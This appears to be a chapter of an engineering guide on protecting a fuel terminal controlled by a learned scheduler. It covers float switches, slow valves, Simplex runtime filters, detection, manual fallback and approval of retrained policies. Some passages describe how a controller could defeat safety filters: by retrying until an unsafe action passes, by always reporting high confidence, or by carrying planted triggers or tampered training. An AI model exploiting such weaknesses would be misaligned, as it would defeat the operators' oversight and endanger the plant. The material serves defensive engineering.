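Freeman and colleagues take their categories from the five functions that the US standards agency NIST listed in its cybersecurity framework in April 2020: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Earlier phases cover identification, so the fourth phase covers the rest. Protection comes first because only a protection removes the adversary's ability to cause the event. The other three are mitigations, which the team uses when it cannot remove an event or wants a second line of defence. Besides monitoring network traffic, detection includes noticing that a shipment of critical parts never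 arrived, or that a critical system is behaving in a way nobody can explain. Recovery means a full return to normal, which may come long after the plant restarts in a reduced form.

The team walks through each attack scenario and proposes changes. The laboratory suggests inviting experts who had no part in the study, since they may be more objective. For a learned controller, somebody who remembers running the plant by hand would be a good choice.

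### What carries over from the laboratory's method

The laboratory's example of a protection is a float switch that disconnects a pump from its power supply. The same principle applies to a learned controller, because the switch responds to the liquid in the tank regardless of who or what sent the command to fill it. A persistent scheduler makes more demands on the switch, however, so the team needs a better switch or two switches.

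The laboratory's aids for ranking the options transfer less well. Freeman and colleagues suggest considering whether an option is a protection or a mitigation and how effective it would be, and both questions still make sense. They also suggest considering known threat activity, on the grounds that attackers will presumably try proven techniques first. But attackers' habits are not evidence about a fault in the scheduler's training, and this policy may have a clean record only because it has not yet met the conditions that would make it fail.

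Their last aid is attack difficulty. A harder attack is presumably less likely, because it costs more or needs rarer skills. But the scheduler can burst the pipe with a single command, just as it can order an ordinary stop. The team could instead rank the options by the event's severity, the time before damage occurs, and how much the remaining risk depends on the controller behaving well.

### The order of choice

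The order below is an adaptation that follows the earlier ranking of limits and lists the options that depend least on software, maintenance and people first.

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Remove authority the controller does not need | Cheap, and leaves nothing to test or repair | Permissions tend to creep back; does nothing about a command that never comes |
| Resize or slow equipment | Works on every command sequence, all the time | Costly to reverse; may make another event worse |
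| Add non-programmable protection | Has no software to alter | Can fail silently; usually watches one quantity |
| Add separate programmable protection | Can act on combinations, such as a closing valve at high flow | Someone with access could alter it |
| Filter commands in software | Leaves the controller most of its freedom | Depends on sensors, a model and a backup |
| Monitor and fall back | May catch events nobody foresaw | Acts late, and often relies on people |

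Removing authority is easy to neglect because the money spent on it produces nothing visible. Lampe and Gold advise engineers to sort each component's capabilities into expected, redundant and unused, and to remove any the plant does not need. They point out that a data element in a controller may be both readable and writable by default, so engineers should make it read-only if nothing needs to write to it. Features that only installers or maintenance staff need should be turned off when those staff are not using them.

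The terminal's scheduler needs the inlet valves, the outlet valves and the pump. It does not need the emergency valve, the alarm level, the priority of alarm messages or the maintenance dates. Taking those away removes four of the 12 entries in the authority map, along with the questions the team has to ask about them. For the emergency valve, an electrician should remove the cable, because somebody might restore a software permission during a fault and forget to revoke it again.

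Lampe and Gold distinguish three patterns of physical protection. Engineers can replace a piece of digital logic with a physical mechanism, run a physical mechanism alongside the digital one, or add a physical threshold behind a digital limit, as with the terminal's float switch. A mechanical timer running alongside the scheduler limits it only if the pump needs both of them to allow it to run, rather than either one.

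Lampe and Gold acknowledge that engineered controls are hard to scale, because engineers usually design each one for a particular situation. Idaho National Laboratory released a dataset of engineered controls in January 2026, which should save teams from designing every control themselves. Some of the controls in it are software, so a team has to check which ones its learned controller could reach. A standard security catalogue may be less help. One theme of Lampe's 2026 talk for NIST, *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering*, was a gap in the agency's own families of controls.

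### A backup controller that takes over at a boundary

The best-known software filter is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple controller that can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. At the terminal, it could keep the tank levels from reaching the float switches.

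1. Engineers write a backup with one rule: stop the pump, then close the inlet valve. Closing the valve first would risk a surge.
2. They calculate how far the level can rise after the last moment when all seemed well. If the monitor checks once a minute, a tank at full inflow gains 3.3 cm between checks and at most another 3.3 cm in the minute before the flow stops. With 5 cm for gauge error, the total is about 12 cm.
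3. They set the boundary 20 cm below the float switch, which leaves some margin for a pump that runs too fast.
4. While the level is below the boundary, the monitor passes on the scheduler's commands. Once the level reaches it, the monitor blocks them and the backup takes over.
5. The scheduler gets control back when the level has dropped a metre below the switch. If it got control back at the boundary, the two controllers could alternate every few minutes, and the pump would keep stopping and starting.

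*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) includes switching back among the monitor's functions, and the fifth step shows why engineers have to design the switch back as carefully as the takeover.

The backup does not have to be a good scheduler. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the architecture as separating capability from authority, so the learned controller can be as capable as its designers like but keeps control only while the monitor's conditions hold. However, a backup that only stops the pump would eventually leave the airport without fuel, so the terminal needs a second rule, such as importing 500 m³ an hour into the emptiest tank whenever the stock is low. Six hours a day at that rate meets the airport's demand.

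The backup must still be strong enough when it takes over. *Learning When to Act* (2026) gives a formula for this. Suppose the backup corrects an angle with a force of K times that angle, and the actuator can push no harder than u_max. Beyond an angle of u_max ÷ K, the actuator cannot deliver what the backup commands, so the takeover has to happen at a smaller angle. One of the test systems, a simulated quadcopter, failed a related mathematical check on its backup, but the researchers kept it in the study to see what happened where the guarantee did not apply.

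Simplex can also be too cautious. The learned controller can operate only in the region from which engineers have shown the backup can recover, and a conservative calculation makes that region small. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge the region for mobile robots by recalculating it as conditions change and switching between several backups. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

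The most useful recent result for a CCE team comes from Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. They proved that a filter's guarantee can hold for any controller behind it, including one that is trying to cause harm and one that somebody swaps in halfway through. Over a given period,

chance of a violation ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + …) + η.

Γ is the chance that the filter's estimate of the plant's state is wrong at any time in the period. Each ε is the chance that one check approves something it should not, given that estimate. η is the chance that the engineers' case for the backup fails, and the formula has no term for the controller.

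The ε terms add up quickly. A filter that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so even a one-in-a-million error rate adds about 0.5 to the bound, leaving the bound nearly useless. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed rule with no randomness, which makes every ε zero. The terminal's 20 cm boundary is such a rule.

They also show how a plausible filter fails. Suppose a statistical test examines each proposed action separately and wrongly approves 5% of unsafe ones. If a controller can keep proposing unsafe actions until one passes, and the errors are independent, the chance that one passes within n tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten tries and 92% for fifty. This can happen without malice, because many language-model agents try again after a refusal. The filter needs to approve a whole set of actions at once, with a guarantee that nothing in the set is unsafe.

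The result holds only if the controller has no other route to the actuators and the filter never relaxes because of anything the controller reports. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that skips the check when the controller is highly confident, which an adversarial controller could exploit by always reporting high confidence.

No filter can make up for missing information. Let α be the chance that the filter approves an action in a state where it is unsafe, β the chance that it refuses the same action in a state where it is safe, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the readings distinguish the two states. Wan and colleagues prove that

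α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If a gauge sticks at half full, a half-full tank and a nearly full one give the same reading, so δ is 0. A filter that allows filling 99% of the time when the tank is half full must then also allow it at least 99% of the time when the tank is nearly full. A second, independent level sensor would raise δ, but better software would not. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns learned control in mobile phone networks, examines the same weakness when an attacker falsifies the monitor's readings.

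*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a monitor needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, since an alarm alone changes nothing. Before relying on a filter, a team would have to show separately that its readings are trustworthy, that it can override the controller, and that it reacts faster than the hazard develops. The terminal's filter would probably react fast enough for an overfill, which takes minutes, but not for a surge, which takes seconds.

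### Closing the terminal's gaps

For the overfill, the team adds the second float switch, which cuts the pump's power at a different point. It also gives maintenance staff sole control of the test dates. The filter is worth having too, mainly because it prevents the trips that interrupt the import.

Removing the scheduler's connection to the emergency valve does not prevent the surge, because operators can still close the valve at full flow, for example in response to a high-level alarm. Preventing the surge requires changing the valve itself.

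Engineers could make the valve close more slowly. By the earlier estimate, a 30-second closure adds only 3.6 bar if it is steady, but if the valve cuts nearly all the flow in the last sixth of its travel, the closure in effect takes 5 seconds and adds the full 18 bar. Pumps and Systems, a trade magazine, warns that simple rules for closing times are not always conservative for this sort of reason. With a closing time of two minutes, the last sixth takes 20 seconds and adds a little over 5 bar. Even if the pump is producing its maximum of 13 bar, the total is about 18 bar, which is within the pipe's rating of 20. The ordinary valves should also take two minutes to close, because at 60 seconds they narrowly fail the same test. A fixed restriction in the valve's actuator should set the speed, so that nobody can change it from a screen.

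The team then has to check that slower valves do not bring back the overfill. At full flow, about 33 m³ enters the tank during the two minutes a valve takes to close, raising the level by 7 cm. The float switches stop the pump without using the valve, so they work as before. If both switches fail, the fuel takes 15 minutes to rise from the upper switch to the rim, provided the upper switch is no higher than the original one. The operators must now start closing the valve within 13 minutes of the fuel reaching the upper switch. They also need to stop the pump, which would otherwise overheat against the closed valve.

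The main drawback of a slower emergency valve is that if a pipe breaks beyond it, up to 33 m³ of fuel could escape while the valve closes, compared with 1.4 m³ before. That may be acceptable if the fuel would collect inside a walled area, but not if it would reach a river.

The alternative is to keep the fast valve and fit a surge relief vessel, a tank next to the valve that takes in fuel when the pressure rises. Suppose it holds the pressure at 18 bar, which is 5 bar above the pump's maximum. The moving column of fuel then stops in about 10.6 seconds, and the vessel takes in about 1.5 m³:

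stopping time = density × pipe length × flow speed ÷ extra pressure = 800 × 3,000 × 2.2 ÷ 500,000 ≈ 10.6 seconds.

The vessel is small for 300 tonnes of moving fuel, but it has weaknesses the slow valve does not. Somebody can leave its inlet shut, its gas charge can escape unnoticed, and it would still be full if a second closure came soon after the first. The slow valve is the better choice unless the leak rules it out.

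Slower valves also reduce wear. In the earlier example, a scheduler that imported at half flow in five-minute bursts would crack a weld in less than four years. With two-minute valves, each pressure swing falls from nearly 9 bar to under 3. Weld life rises roughly with the cube of that reduction, so the weld would last more than a century.

AIChE's *Avoiding Water Hammer and Other Hydraulic Transients* (2023) warns that closing a valve too fast can cause damage on both sides of it, and that starting and stopping pumps can produce pressure waves similar to those from valves. The float switches stop a pump abruptly, so the engineers should model that as well. *How to Mitigate Water Hammer in Pumping Systems* recommends specialist calculations for complex installations.

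The terminal guards against a supply stop by keeping a minimum stock of 6,000 m³, enough for two days, because no device can rule one out. A device could start the pump when stocks ran low, but it could not make the supplier deliver, and it would add another way to fill a tank by mistake. To enforce the minimum without the scheduler, engineers can put a low-level float switch 4 m above the floor of each of the three tanks and wire each switch to its own bell. If the switches work and all three bells are silent, each tank holds at least 2,000 m³, so the total is at least 6,000 m³. This arrangement reduces flexibility, because emptying one tank rings its bell even when the other two are full.

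After the bell rings, people have to run the import. Lampe and Gold recommend a manual mode that a few people can operate, clear written procedures, and regular drills, including planning for "A Day Without Automation". At the terminal, one operator could import 500 m³ an hour for six hours a day. At that rate, even the old emergency valve could not have pushed the pipe past its rating. If operators fill the wrong tank once in 200 attempts, as in Chambers's example, they would make about two such errors in a year of daily imports by hand, so the float switches remain essential.

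Few organisations seem ready to operate manually for long. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), only 15% of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The article takes the figure from the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, which argues that resilience should be a central aim of American policy on AI security. A learned controller could easily be out of service for weeks while investigators work out what went wrong. Plants that already have plans for running in isolation during a cyberattack could reuse them. Nozomi Networks' *CI Fortify*, a blog post from a security vendor, describes joint guidance from the Five Eyes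 countries on running in isolation.

The minimum stock could run out before a burst pipe is repaired, because the repair could take longer than two days. A road tanker carries about 40 m³, so replacing the pipeline's deliveries by road would take 75 tankers a day. The slower valves therefore protect the airport's supply as well as the pipe.

### Detection when the controller defined "normal"

Many monitoring systems learn what is normal from a plant's records and raise an alarm when something deviates from it. If the scheduler was running the terminal while those records accumulated, its behavior is the baseline. A scheduler that has always let the stock drift down, or has always ended imports with the fastest valve, therefore looks normal, and an operator who takes over and runs the plant sensibly may set off the alarm.

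The team needs standards that do not come from the controller. One is the records from before the controller was installed, if the plant has not changed much since. Another is the backup's rule, because engineers can log what the backup would have done and look at the cases where that differs most from what the controller did.

Physics is the most dependable standard for checking a plant's readings. *BALLAST* checks whether the water entering and leaving a simulated treatment plant accounts for the change in its tanks, and raises an alarm when the sensors agree with the plant's digital model but the quantities do not add up. At the terminal, an hour of full inflow into one tank should raise its level by 2 m. If the flow meter shows 1,000 m³ and the gauge has not moved, one of them is wrong, whatever the monitoring system has learned. The same arithmetic can be used to detect a slow drain.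 A scheduler that imports 2,500 m³ a day against a demand of 3,000 m³ takes 18 days to run full tanks down to the bells, but a check for several consecutive days of falling total stock would detect the drain in the first week.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that a company can conceal declining safety by raising alarm thresholds merely to reduce the number of interventions. Training the policy with its filter in place can also hide a problem, because the policy may learn to run right up to the boundary and leave the filter to stop it. Engineers who train it this way should record the action the policy proposed, not the safe one that replaced it. *BALLAST* notes that recording the replacement, although it seems natural, teaches the agent that the safe default is bad.

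### Response and return to service

A person must be able to disconnect the scheduler without relying on the scheduler's own equipment. A hand switch that physically breaks the scheduler's output wires would allow this. A button on the operator's screen might not, if its signal passes through the station that runs the policy.

Disconnecting the scheduler without stopping the pump can be dangerous, because some equipment holds its last command when the signal disappears. A scheduler cut off in the middle of an import could leave the pump running and the inlet open, so the hand switch should also stop the pump. The stock then falls, and the operators have two days, or more if the tanks were fuller, to start importing by hand. One person on every shift needs the authority to use the switch without asking anyone.

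The fallback also has to work when it is needed. If the backup controller shares a gauge with the scheduler or has not run for a year, nobody knows whether it will. Lampe and Gold point out that secondary controllers and similar safeguards are often digital and therefore also exposed. The terminal could run on the backup for one day each month to test the equipment and give the operators practice.

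The rule of taking the scheduler out of service after one unexplained trip depends on what counts as an explanation, so the company should decide that before the first trip. A reasonable standard is that engineers have found a cause, shown that it produces the trip, and fixed it. For example, "the tank was fuller than usual" describes the trip but doesn't explain it. The person who decides whether a trip has been explained should not have a bonus that depends on the energy savings.

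The hardest decision is whether to trust a retrained copy. Freeman and colleagues describe cases where an organisation cannot run the same system again because the risk of another attack is too high, and others where it is confident that it can replace what was affected. Retraining may not achieve that replacement. If the engineers use the same simulator and reward, the new policy may well learn the same fault, and if somebody tampered with the training files, it may inherit the tampering.

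*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical test for deciding whether to deploy a learned policy. A search program looks for the stress conditions, such as sensor noise and delay, under which the policy goes from safe to unsafe. A second program, trained on 200 other policies, uses the results to predict whether the policy will fail too often. The researchers then add a safety margin based on the prediction errors for about 500 further policies. The test returns deploy, do not deploy, or abstain. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant.

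In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the policies that the test approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. That is a good result for one decision, but a company that approved a new version every month would have about a 42% chance of approving at least one unsafe policy in a year, if the errors were independent. When conditions differed from the assumed ones by 30%, the error rate rose to 19.4%, or 9.2% if the researchers kept recalibrating. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies only to the simulator.

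The test also assumes that the new policy comes from the same population as the ones used for calibration. A tampered policy does not, and a planted trigger might never appear in the test conditions. The test therefore helps somewhat against faulty training but very little against an adversary. Conventional controllers did not do well either, so a familiar fallback also needs testing. On the same measure, 22.3% of PID controllers were unsafe, as were 11.2% of robust model predictive controllers, which plan ahead with a model of the plant and allow for errors in it.

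The terminal is better off not relying on the approval. With two float switches, slow valves and a protected stock, mistakenly approving a bad policy would mostly lead to wasted energy, trips and some days of manual work.

### What the joint guidance asks for

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, issued voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical processes. Agencies from five other countries joined them.

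It asks operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, and warns that when an AI system influences control directly, problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI updates the control logic, owners should use safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to create points at which a person steps in. This is sensible but hard to apply to a controller that acts every few seconds, because a person can approve the limits within which it acts but not each action.

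The agencies want every AI-enabled process to have a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to switch. They also want plants' safety and incident procedures to include ways to bypass or replace the AI, and plants to be able to turn off AI features built into vendors' products. Logs should give the AI its own identity, which would help investigators work out whether the scheduler or an operator closed a valve. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", but they do not explicitly extend this to a small policy trained by reinforcement learning.

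The guidance is less helpful when the model itself is the source of harm. Its table of risks, which it describes as incomplete, covers manipulation by attackers, poor data, drift, unexplained decisions, false alarms and fabricated answers, but not a controller that causes damage by doing what its reward encouraged. Its examples of AI at the level of local controllers are tasks such as detecting anomalies and balancing loads, and none is a policy like Fadhili's. The advice on incident response covers malicious activity against an AI system and the failure of one, and a scheduler that slowly drains the tanks may look like neither.

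Two pieces of its advice need care in a CCE study. The agencies suggest that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. An anomaly detector that learned from the controller's own behaviour would be worse than fixed setpoints, so the terminal should keep the fixed limits and add the detector to them. The agencies also advise continuously updating models with new plant data, but every update changes something the analysis may depend on.

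### What reopens the analysis

Wan and colleagues argue that engineers can retrain or replace a controller without a new safety argument, as long as the filter, its state estimate and the backup stay the same. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends joint checks of detection errors, response delays and the ability to recover after any change to the policy, the monitor or the backup. A CCE team can reconcile the two by asking which results depended on the policy. The calculations of what any command could do remain valid after retraining because they cover every command, whatever the policy. The team has to redo the search for triggers and update the monitoring thresholds and the operators' expectations, since these were based on the old policy.

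| Change | What the team rechecks | Example at the terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Triggers, monitoring thresholds, the record of explained trips | The new policy imports at night, when one person is on shift |
| New reward | All of the above, and which margins the reward makes it profitable to erode | A bonus for fewer pump starts leads to longer imports and fuller tanks |
| New write permission | The authority map, and every event that the team screened out as unreachable | The scheduler may now order fuel from the supplier's depot |
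| Changed plant | Every physical bound | A larger pump delivers 1,500 m³ an hour |
| Changed filter, backup or staffing | Takeover times and drills | The operator who knew the manual procedure retires |

The larger pump could make protections that used to work inadequate. It moves the fuel 50% faster, so a closure that added just over 5 bar adds about 8. If the new pump also reaches 13 bar, the total is about 21 bar and the slow valve no longer protects the pipe. The time from the float switch to the rim also falls from 15 minutes to 10. The people who look after the scheduler may never hear about these changes, because they don't involve the scheduler. Growth in the airport's demand can also weaken a protection, because at 4,000 m³ a day the minimum stock lasts only a day and a half.

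Upgrades can also add permissions that nobody requested. A control system upgrade may include built-in AI functions, as CENTUM's did. Lampe and Gold describe how a firmware update to an ultrasonic level sensor could change how often it reports, which could delay a tank alarm. The purchasing and maintenance departments therefore need to know which changes to bring to the team.

An outsider can often recognise a poor analysis without checking the calculations:

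- The team struck events off the list because the policy "has never done that".
- Every event involves a harmful command, and none involves a command that fails to arrive.
- The report cites a clean simulator search but does not record which protections the simulator assumed were working.
- The word "protected" appears without a failure rate, a test interval or the date of the last test.
- The controller, its filter and its backup all run in the same station and read the same gauge.
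- The number of trips fell soon after somebody raised a threshold.
- Nobody on the night shift can say where the disconnect switch is, or when anyone last used it.
- The developers of the policy wrote the analysis by themselves.
- The managers who approved the plan cannot name the risks they accepted. Freeman and colleagues regard an organisation that accepts a risk it does not know about as the worst case.
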